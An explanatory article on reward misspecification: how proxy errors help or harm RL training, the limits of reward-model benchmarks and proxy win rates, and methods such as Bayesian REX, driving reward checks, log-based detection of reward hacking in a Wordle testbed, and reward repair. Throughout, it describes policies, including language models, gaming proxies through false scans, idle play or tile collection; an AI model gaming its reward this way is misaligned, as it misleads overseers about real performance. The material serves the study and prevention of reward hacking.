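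The average reward is 0.05 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.45 = 0. By the rule for logits, the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.05 and the mediocre one's at 0.4. The mediocre response gains so much faster that the probability of the best response falls at first, even though training uses the true reward. The policy comes to give the mediocre response nearly all the time and takes a very long time to move away from it.

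Now suppose a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1. The average reward becomes −0.9, the best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.095, and the mediocre response's logit falls at a rate of 0.05, so the policy moves directly to the best response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough initially.

They sort errors by their effect on training:

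| Error in the proxy | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful, can cause reward hacking |
| A bad but likely response gets a middling reward | Harmful, the policy can get stuck on it |
| A wrong reward is below the policy's initial average | Harmless, unless the response is the best one |
| A very unlikely response gets a wrong reward | Harmless for a limited time |
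| A mediocre but likely response gets a low reward | Can help |

The time limit in the fourth row matters because an error that is harmless early in training can become harmful later. Suppose the robot starts from P1 and trains on the scanner proxy. A false scan earns the highest reward, 2, but its probability is only 0.01, so its logit initially rises at a rate of 0.012, compared with 0.111 for careful delivery. At first the robot delivers carefully more often and makes fewer false scans, but with enough training it ends up scanning falsely every time. This is consistent with the theorem, because the longer training lasts, the smaller the initial probability must be for the error to remain harmless.

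The analysis uses a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple policy. To test the idea on real language models, Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure. Their harm-aware accuracy does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse responses score below the initial policy's average score on that prompt, which they estimated from ten samples. The measure therefore depends on the policy as well as on the reward model.

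They trained four language models, each with 13 reward models, and again used ArmoRM as the gold model. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in the gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to produce did not consistently help. When they measured accuracy on prompts from RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, the predictions became much worse.

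One reward model in their appendix shows how much the policy matters. This small InternLM2 model was 82.8 percent accurate on the stored training pairs, more accurate than seven of the other twelve reward models.

| Language model | Change in gold score with the InternLM2 reward model | Range for the other 12 reward models |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | +0.28 | +0.21 to +0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | +0.22 | +0.24 to +0.37 |
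| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −1.95 | +0.35 to +0.46 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | −0.97 | +2.01 to +2.26 |

Training on this reward model gave the OLMo model its best result, by a narrow margin, but made two of the other models much worse. The decline was not an artifact of scoring with the gold model, since a GPT model that compared responses from before and after training preferred those of the trained Llama-3.2-1B only 0.9 percent of the time. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the decline either, and ranked this reward model above four others for the same language model.

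Reward errors can also help or harm training when a program checks the responses. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints at once, such as beginning a response with a verb. When the initial model already satisfied one constraint far more often than the other, giving half the reward for each sometimes taught it only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that satisfied both could teach both, but in the main setting this succeeded in about half the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither constraint.

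### Winning by the proxy

Developers also report win rates, the share of comparisons in which the optimised policy's response beats one from the initial policy. If the reward model's own scores determine the winner, the win rate is very weak evidence of true quality.

If a reward model picks the best of n responses and then compares it with one more response from the same policy, the win rate does not depend on the reward model. Without ties, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to have the highest score, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). A reward model that scored responses at random would give the same win rate. *Privacy Without Regret* (Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury, 2026) contrasts this with an earlier result that the regret of best-of-n can grow roughly with the square root of n when the reward model is imperfect.

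Suppose the true reward of replies is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them all correctly except for one in 1,000, which is worthless but scores about 2. The reward model ranks 99.8 percent of random pairs of replies correctly.

| n | Win rate by the proxy | Chance of a worthless reply | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 1% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 10% | 0.90 |
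| 1,000 | 99.9% | 63% | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 0.00 |

The best possible true reward is 1, so regret rises from 0.1 to 1 while the win rate approaches 100 percent. The reward model's accuracy is the same in every row.

Jain and colleagues propose adding random noise to the scores before choosing a response, which also protects the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. In this example, with very many candidates and a suitable amount of noise, the win rate judged by the proxy is only 66 percent, but the true reward is about 0.65. That reward is much higher than after the collapse at n = 10,000, though lower than with ordinary best-of-100. A policy can therefore be better even though its win rate by the proxy is lower.

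An independent judge avoids this circularity. The 0.9 percent for Llama-3.2-1B was also a win rate, but the judge was a GPT model that had not supplied the training reward.

### Are benchmarks still useful as filters?

One reading of this evidence is that benchmarks are useful for weeding out poor reward models. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) designed a benchmark to predict the results of training. They measured reward models in 12 ways across 12 domains, trained language models with them and had people on a public platform judge the results, to find which measures were most informative. PPO results also drop for the reward models with the lowest RewardBench 2 scores, which further supports this reading.

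Eleven of the 13 reward models that Shang and colleagues used have published RewardBench 2 scores, which allow a rough check. Discarding the two that scored below 50 would have prevented both collapses, because the InternLM2 model that caused them scored 39.0. It would have reduced the best available gain for the OLMo model only from 0.28 to 0.27. But we chose this cut-off with hindsight, and only one reward model caused a collapse. The other discarded model had the lowest score, 30.6, yet training on it gave the second-best result for Llama-3.2-3B.

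Among the highest-scoring reward models, test scores did not predict training results. The reward model with the top score, 84.1, ranked among the four worst for training each of the four language models. Its disagreement with the gold model might explain this, but the GPT judge also ranked it second from last for both Llama models.

Results from other developers are consistent with the view that tests on fixed responses only distinguish reward models that differ widely in quality. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. Those with higher RewardBench scores were generally better, and training with the largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark. But a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better policy, and the reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. The policy trained with the smallest reward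 model tended to raise its reward by writing longer responses, a habit that appears only during training.

*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On one dataset, the accuracy of the verdicts had a correlation of only 0.37 with the results of training, while a score that also checked the reasons reached 0.95. However, all the accuracies lay between 73 and 76 percent, which is too little variation to predict much.

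How well a benchmark predicts downstream results also depends on its design. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models respect individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Both are higher than those of the two benchmarks it was compared with, but still low.

The second reading is that a reward model can be judged only together with the policy it will train. The InternLM2 results are hard to explain any other way, because the accuracy was the same in all four cases. Razin and colleagues found a milder form of this dependence in four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that raised the gold score the most was not the same for every initial policy.

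The second reading is better supported for choosing between reasonably good reward models, while the first is enough for rejecting very inaccurate ones. A benchmark score doesn't guarantee safety under either reading. Even reward variance and harm-aware accuracy, which take the policy into account, describe it only at the start of training.

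## Which evaluations can expose a bad proxy?

The flaw in the delivery robot's scanner proxy appears only when the robot makes false scans. An evaluator can test for this with a probe policy, a policy chosen to test a reward function rather than to do the job. Under the proxy, always scanning falsely has a value of 20, and always delivering carefully has a value of 10. The evaluator can tell that this order is wrong without a formula for the true reward, just by knowing that a robot that delivers nothing is worse than one that delivers everything.

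Comparing two policies also does not depend on the zero point of the reward scale, because potential-based shaping shifts every policy's value by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

### Scoring a policy under many reward functions

The available evidence usually fits many reward functions. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to test policies. Its method, Bayesian REX, takes demonstrations (recorded runs) that somebody has ranked from worst to best and draws a large sample of reward functions that fit the ranking. If a policy scores well under some of them and terribly under others, the evidence doesn't support its high score.

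To measure the fit, the method assumes that people usually prefer the run with the higher total reward, but sometimes make mistakes. If a reward function gives run i a total of R(i) and run j a total of R(j), the probability that a person prefers j is

e^R(j) / ( e^R(i) + e^R(j) )

If the total rewards differ by 2, this probability is 88 percent. Multiplying the probabilities for all the ranked pairs gives the likelihood of the whole ranking.

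The sampler starts with a random reward function and repeatedly proposes a small change. It accepts the change if it makes the ranking more likely. Otherwise, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. After enough steps, it visits reward functions roughly in proportion to their probability given the ranking.

Evaluating a policy separately under each of 100,000 reward functions would take far too long. Brown and colleagues avoid this by using a neural network to turn each game screen into 64 numbers, called features, and making the reward a weighted sum of them. They train the network once and then freeze it, so the sampler changes only the weights. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of its expected feature totals, which they estimate from 100 runs. If each row of a matrix W holds one sampled set of weights, and the vector Φ holds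 the policy's feature totals, the product

WΦ

lists the policy's value under every sampled reward function. The feature totals play the part that occupancies played earlier.

Twelve demonstrations give 66 pairs to compare. Using these pairs, an ordinary laptop produced 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes. An older method needed more than 10 hours to produce one, because it has to train an agent for every proposed reward function.

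For the robot, the features can simply be the three actions. Suppose ranked runs of P0 have settled the rewards for careful and hasty deliveries at 1 and 0.5 but leave the false scan open, and three sampled reward functions give it −1, 1 and 3:

| Policy | Discounted counts (careful, hasty, false) | Value if false scan = −1 | Value if 1 | Value if 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 6, 4, 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
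| P1 | 6, 3.9, 0.1 | 7.85 | 8.05 | 8.25 | 8.05 |
| Always scan falsely | 0, 0, 10 | −10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

The policy of always scanning falsely has the highest mean, so an evaluator who looked only at the mean would choose it, even though it also has the lowest value in any column. With a large sample, the minimum depends too much on a few odd reward functions, so Brown and colleagues use the 5th percentile, the value that a policy exceeds under 95 percent of the sampled reward functions.

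### Doing nothing in Atari games

One test of this method used Atari games. The rankings came from the game scores, but the method did not use the scores themselves. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, the test compared four policies, A to D, from successive stages of training on the true score. The sampled reward functions ranked all four correctly. However, the better policies also survived longer, so a reward function that gave a small reward for every step would have ranked them correctly too.

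To test this explanation, Brown and colleagues added a policy that does nothing. It stays alive until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps.

| Policy | Mean predicted value | 5th percentile | Game score | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

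The learned rewards favour D per step, giving it about 0.019 on average against about 0.001 for doing nothing, but doing nothing earns a higher total because its runs last much longer. Adding a positive constant to every reward is harmless for the delivery robot, whose runs never end, but in a game it favours whichever policy lasts longest. The 5th percentile reveals the problem because the learned rewards differ slightly in the value they assign to an idle step, and those differences add up over 99,994 steps.

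In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the same percentile gave a false alarm. Brown and colleagues trained a policy on the most probable of the sampled reward functions and compared it with one that never releases the ball:

| Policy | Mean | 5th percentile | Mean with two more rankings | 5th percentile with two more rankings | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 | 41.2 |
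| Trained on the learned reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 | 401.0 |
| Do nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 | 0 |

The best policy looked the most dangerous when judged by the 5th percentile as first calculated. The best demonstration had scored only 32, so no ranked run had reached the upper rows of bricks, and reward functions that punished hitting them still fitted the evidence. A low percentile is a sign of missing evidence, which may turn out to favour the policy. Brown and colleagues then added two runs to the ranking, placing one from the trained policy above all 12 demonstrations and one from the idle policy below them. Those two judgements were enough to correct the predictions for both policies.

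Seaquest shows the opposite failure. The idle policy again scored zero, but its 5th percentile was 842.5, while none of the four partly trained policies got above 25.4. Almost all the sampled reward functions overvalued the idle policy, so they disagreed too little to reveal the error. Ranking a single stretch of idle play below the demonstrations lowered the idle policy's 5th percentile to −578.2, but someone first had to think of testing idle play.

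Shared errors are especially likely when the features leave something out. Suppose the delivery company learns weights for parcels scanned, minutes taken and damage reports from its scanner log. Any weights that reward scans and penalise the other two rank a false scan first, so the company could draw a million such reward functions and they would all agree. Brown and colleagues say their bounds depend on good features, accurate rankings and a sampler that has run long enough. They leave detecting missing features to future work.

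The method also has trouble with policies trained on its own rewards. In Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues compared 2,000-step runs of three policies. One, produced by an earlier version of the method, dodged left and right between the enemies' lines of fire, and it correctly had the lowest 5th percentile. But a policy trained on the learned reward had a 5th percentile of 38.1, about twice the 19.5 of a policy trained on the game score, although it scored 649 points and the other scored 2,135. Training had already selected it for doing well under one of the reward functions that fitted the ranking, so doing well under similar ones was weak evidence that it played well.

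Differences in run length are easier to handle. In Space Invaders, a human player who hid behind a barrier without shooting scored 0 but got a better 5th percentile than one who shot only the aliens in two columns and scored 315. When Brown and colleagues compared only the first 600 steps of each run, the three highest-scoring styles of play ranked in the top three.

The method used to sample reward functions also matters. Randomly switching off parts of a network produces many reward functions with less computation, but in Breakout it gave the idle policy a 5th percentile of 3,912, compared with 28.5 for policy D.

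### Comparing runs by hand

An evaluator can also write down the runs to compare, without having a policy that produces them. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) recommends this as one of eight checks on a reward function. The designer picks two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way, adds up the reward for each, and checks whether the better drive has the higher total.

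A reward function for a self-driving car might subtract 1 for every second on the road and 50 for a crash, which ends the drive. A car that waits safely in a traffic jam for two minutes then gets −120, while one that crashes straight away gets about −50. Each penalty may have looked reasonable to the designer, and evaluating a policy that never crashes would not reveal that the reward function favors an immediate crash over a long wait.

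A designer can also calculate the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected reward, and compare it with the risk that people actually accept. Suppose another reward function gives 10 for arriving, −50 for crashing and 0 for never leaving the garage. If the car crashes with probability p, its expected reward is 10(1 − p) − 50p, which is zero when p is one in six. Under this reward function, a car that crashes on one trip in six on average is as good as a parked one. The penalty would have to be about 10 million to lower the break-even risk to one crash in a million trips.

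Knox and colleagues applied their checks to reward functions from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. The first three checks are for unsafe shaping, orderings that contradict human consensus, and the wrong tolerance for risk. Most of the reward functions failed the tests in these checks, and on many of the tests all of them failed.

Knox and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or steering straight, instead of the results of good driving. They admit that this count involves judgement. One reward function penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was behaving unpredictably. They advise designers to define the true reward and any shaping separately, and to report a policy's return under both.

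The remaining checks ask about these problems:

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Loopholes | Trained policies repeatedly do something unwanted that the reward encourages |
| Missing outcomes | The reward is indifferent to something people care about |
| Double counting | Two parts of the reward measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the agent performs well |
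| Incomplete description | Nobody has stated when a run ends, the discount factor or the length of a step |

Knox and colleagues treat a loophole as a definite fault, as they do a failure on any of the first three checks. They treat the other four signs as warnings.

Comparing runs by hand requires much less information than EPIC or STARC, which need the true reward or a close substitute. A few rankings are enough to reject a proxy. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the comparisons cover only failures that somebody has imagined and cases where people agree. Driving affects passengers, pedestrians, manufacturers and regulators, whose interests may differ, and Knox and colleagues found no established way to measure how well a reward function serves such a group.

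### Rewards tuned to one learning algorithm

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Allievi, Stone and colleagues, 2023) studies what it describes as the usual way of designing rewards, which is to train a policy on a candidate reward, watch what it does and adjust the reward. Designers do this because the true measure of success is often too sparse to learn from, for instance 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise. They replace it with a reward that gives more frequent feedback, and keep changing that reward until the agent does well on the original measure.

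The experiments confirmed that designers can overfit a reward function to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. When that happens, a good final policy is evidence that the reward works with that combination, but the reward may work badly with a different algorithm. An evaluator can check for overfitting by training new policies with other algorithms and settings, then judging all of them by the original measure.

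In a controlled study of experts designing rewards, Allievi and colleagues again found overfitting. The experts typically weighed how good each action was in each state, whereas the agent maximises the total over a whole run. For example, an expert might reasonably give 5 for reaching a goal and 0.1 for every step spent close to it. If reaching the goal ends the run, an agent that waits nearby for 100 steps collects 10, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

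### Evaluating a new policy from old logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a new policy from the logs of a reference policy, without running the new one. The usual method gives each logged run an importance weight, which says how much more likely the run would have been under the new policy:

w = π(a₀|s₀)/π₀(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁) × …

Here π is the new policy and π₀ is the reference policy. The transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. A common estimate of the new policy's value is the weighted average Σ wG / Σ w, where G is the return of a run.

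This average is unreliable if a few runs carry most of the weight. The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size equals the number of logged runs if all the weights are equal, and 1 if a single run has all the weight. In large samples, the effective sample size divided by the number of logged runs is about 1/(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the distributions of runs that the two policies produce.

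In 1,000 logged actions, P1 makes about 10 false scans. To evaluate a policy that always scans falsely, we give each of those 10 a weight of 100 and the deliveries a weight of 0, so the effective sample size is 10, or a 0.01 share of the logged actions. For runs of six actions, the share is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion, so the logs almost certainly contain no usable run. The best policy, which always delivers carefully, has a share of 0.6 for single actions but only 0.6⁶, or 0.047, for runs of six. A tiny effective sample size therefore shows that the policy has changed a lot, but the change may be an improvement.

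If the logs record only scanner rewards, even perfect weights give only the new policy's proxy value.

### Can the logs reveal reward hacking?

Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, tested whether the breakdown of these estimates could itself be a sign of reward hacking. In this forum post, a language model with half a billion parameters plays a word game with 156 possible words, and the log-based results come from a single random seed. The small scale made every importance weight exact and allowed Roussel to run each policy and check the estimates.

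In Wordle, the player has six guesses to find a secret word. A green tile marks a correct letter in the correct place, and a yellow tile marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The true score was higher for games solved in fewer guesses. The proxy gave more reward for yellow tiles than for green ones, yet it seemed credible at first because the reference policy earned 1.72 times as much proxy reward as random guessing, and its proxy reward had a correlation of 0.67 with the true score.

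Seven attempts at reinforcement learning on flawed proxies like this one did not produce a hacked policy. In some of them, the model got better at Wordle instead, because exploiting the proxy was worth only about 0.03 or 0.04 more than solving the game. When Roussel increased this difference, games grew longer partway through training, but the effect was gone by the end. Removing the KL penalty did not produce a hacked policy either.

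Roussel therefore wrote a program that collects yellow tiles and trained the model to imitate it. One version collects tiles for the first four or five guesses and then tries to solve the game. On 200 shared secret words, it compared as follows with the reference policy and with the model from which both had started:

| Policy | Share of games solved | Graded true score | Proxy score | Average guesses |
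|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.390 | 5.01 |
| Reference policy | 0.580 | 0.256 | 0.396 | 4.97 |
| Hacked policy | 0.645 | 0.207 | 0.527 | 5.35 |

An evaluator comparing policies by the share of games solved would have preferred the hacked one. Which policy looks better depends on how the evaluator counts success, as with METR's rescoring of cheating attempts. Someone who cares only whether the model finds the word could reasonably call the hacked policy an improvement.

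I would also be cautious about the size of the fall in the true score. An earlier candidate showed a larger fall, of 0.051, but the fall disappeared when Roussel retrained the policy twice and compared the results on shared words. The final policy was evaluated with that better comparison, but the only repeat was an identical rerun. It reproduced the same numbers, which checks the code but is not an independent replication.

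For the log-based test, the reference policy played 2,000 games, choosing a random word 15 percent of the time so that every word had some chance of appearing. Roussel decided in advance to trust an estimate only if the effective sample size was at least 5 percent of the games. "Rare guesses" in the table are words that the reference policy would choose almost only through this random exploration:

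| New policy | Estimated proxy score | Measured proxy score | Effective share of games | Rare guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference recipe with other settings | 0.397 | 0.385 to 0.401 | 0.64 | 5% |
| Trained on the proxy but not hacked | 0.396 | 0.382 | 0.48 | 2% |
| Worse on both scores | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Much better player | 0.492 | 0.492 | 0.03 | 1% |
| Higher proxy, true score unchanged | 0.504 | 0.563 | 0.00 | 12% |
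| Hacked, solves more games | 0.507 | 0.524 | 0.00 | 15% |
| Hacked, solves few games | 0.321 | 0.443 | 0.00 | 16% |
| Hacked, solves very few games | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.00 | 15% |

Where the logs covered the new policy, the estimates were within about 0.015 of the measured score. The logs lost coverage for all three hacked policies, but they also nearly lost it for the much better player. The policy that was worse on both scores passed the 5 percent test. Loss of coverage is therefore a reason to evaluate a policy directly, but it doesn't show whether the policy is hacked. An estimate can also be right without coverage, and the last hacked policy's estimate was exactly right, though nobody could have known that from the logs.

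The share of rare guesses separates the policies better. Roussel proposes using it to decide which policies to examine first, but does not call it a detector of hacking. The fifth row supports that caution, because a policy whose true score was unchanged made as many rare guesses as the policy that was worse on both. The measure might miss a hacked policy that used only familiar words, or flag a good policy that used unusual ones.

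A fairer test compares policies that have moved equally far from the reference. Roussel adjusted a harmless policy until its importance weights varied about as much as those of the hacked policy that solved more games, then compared six statistics calculated from the logs. Four differed between the two policies in the direction expected of hacking. But all six failed a criterion set in advance, which compared how closely each statistic followed the estimated gap between proxy and true score with how closely it followed distance from the reference. All the hacked policies imitated a program that exploited the same proxy, so hacking that emerges from training could affect the statistics differently.

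### Repairing the proxy

Once an evaluation has found a pair of runs in the wrong order, the comparison can also help to correct the reward. In Breakout, adding two rankings did this for the learned reward functions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* turns the idea into a repeated procedure for a proxy that a person has written. Its method, preference-based reward repair, keeps the proxy and adds a learned correction g:

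repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s,a,s′)

Each round begins by training a policy on the current reward. People then compare its runs with those of a reference policy, and a neural network learns a new correction from all the comparisons so far. Training tends to find actions that the proxy overrates, so the new policy's runs can expose these errors without anyone having to guess in advance which actions to test.

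For the delivery robot, the first round produces a policy that always scans falsely. Anyone who checks what happened to the parcels will prefer P0's runs, although the proxy gives P0 a value of 8 and the other policy 20. Raising the reward for deliveries or lowering it for false scans could correct this ranking. The method penalises corrections to the run people preferred, which favours the second option. It also penalises corrections to pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. Both penalties fade over the rounds, in case the proxy's errors are of another kind.

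Suppose the correction lowers the reward for a false scan from 2 to 0.7. This is now below P0's average of 0.8, as people wanted, and the best policy under the repaired reward is to deliver carefully every time. That policy is better than P0, even though 0.7 is far from the true reward of −1. The repaired proxy is still hackable in the strict sense, because it assigns a value of 7 to always scanning falsely and only 5 to always delivering hastily.

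The paper proves two kinds of guarantee under different assumptions. The first assumes that a run's total reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the method sometimes chooses other pairs of policies to explore. Cumulative regret over T rounds then grows roughly in proportion to √T, so average regret per round shrinks towards zero. This guarantee matches an earlier method's up to constant factors, but it does not cover the version used in the experiments, which omits the extra exploration.

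The second guarantee, for that simpler version, is that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, its true value is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof requires error-free preferences based on how much each run loses compared with optimal behaviour. It also requires that people compare every pair of runs the two policies can produce, and that the repaired reward agree with all the comparisons.

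The trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so no reference run can be better under that reward. Because the policy has not changed since the previous round, people have already compared its runs with the reference runs, and the repaired reward agrees with their choices. They therefore never preferred a reference run, so the trained policy's true value can't be lower than the reference policy's. This doesn't guarantee a value above the reference policy's, and the policy might keep changing.

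The experiments used the pandemic, glucose and traffic simulations and a harder version of the tomato grid. A program supplied the preferences by comparing true rewards, with some random errors, so the second guarantee does not strictly apply here. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, learning a correction without the reference policy, and training on the original proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy.

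After two rounds, the repaired rewards led to better policies than every alternative, averaged over three random seeds. The exception was traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. By the end, reward repair had matched or beaten all the alternatives in every environment, and its policies were better than the reference policies. It also worked with a random reference policy, since the reference only needs to provide a useful contrast. A penalty for departing from a random policy would hold training back.

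The new objective and the method of choosing comparisons both contributed to these results. With an ordinary preference-learning objective, training was less stable and the reward model wrongly favoured some of the reference policy's poor actions. Methods that chose comparisons differently were less efficient in every environment except traffic, even when they used the new objective.

New policies trained from scratch on the repaired rewards also did well, which is some evidence that the rewards don't suit only one training run. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, longer training gave equal or better results. In the glucose simulation, it eventually made the policy worse, so the repaired reward still contained errors that training during repair was too short to reveal.
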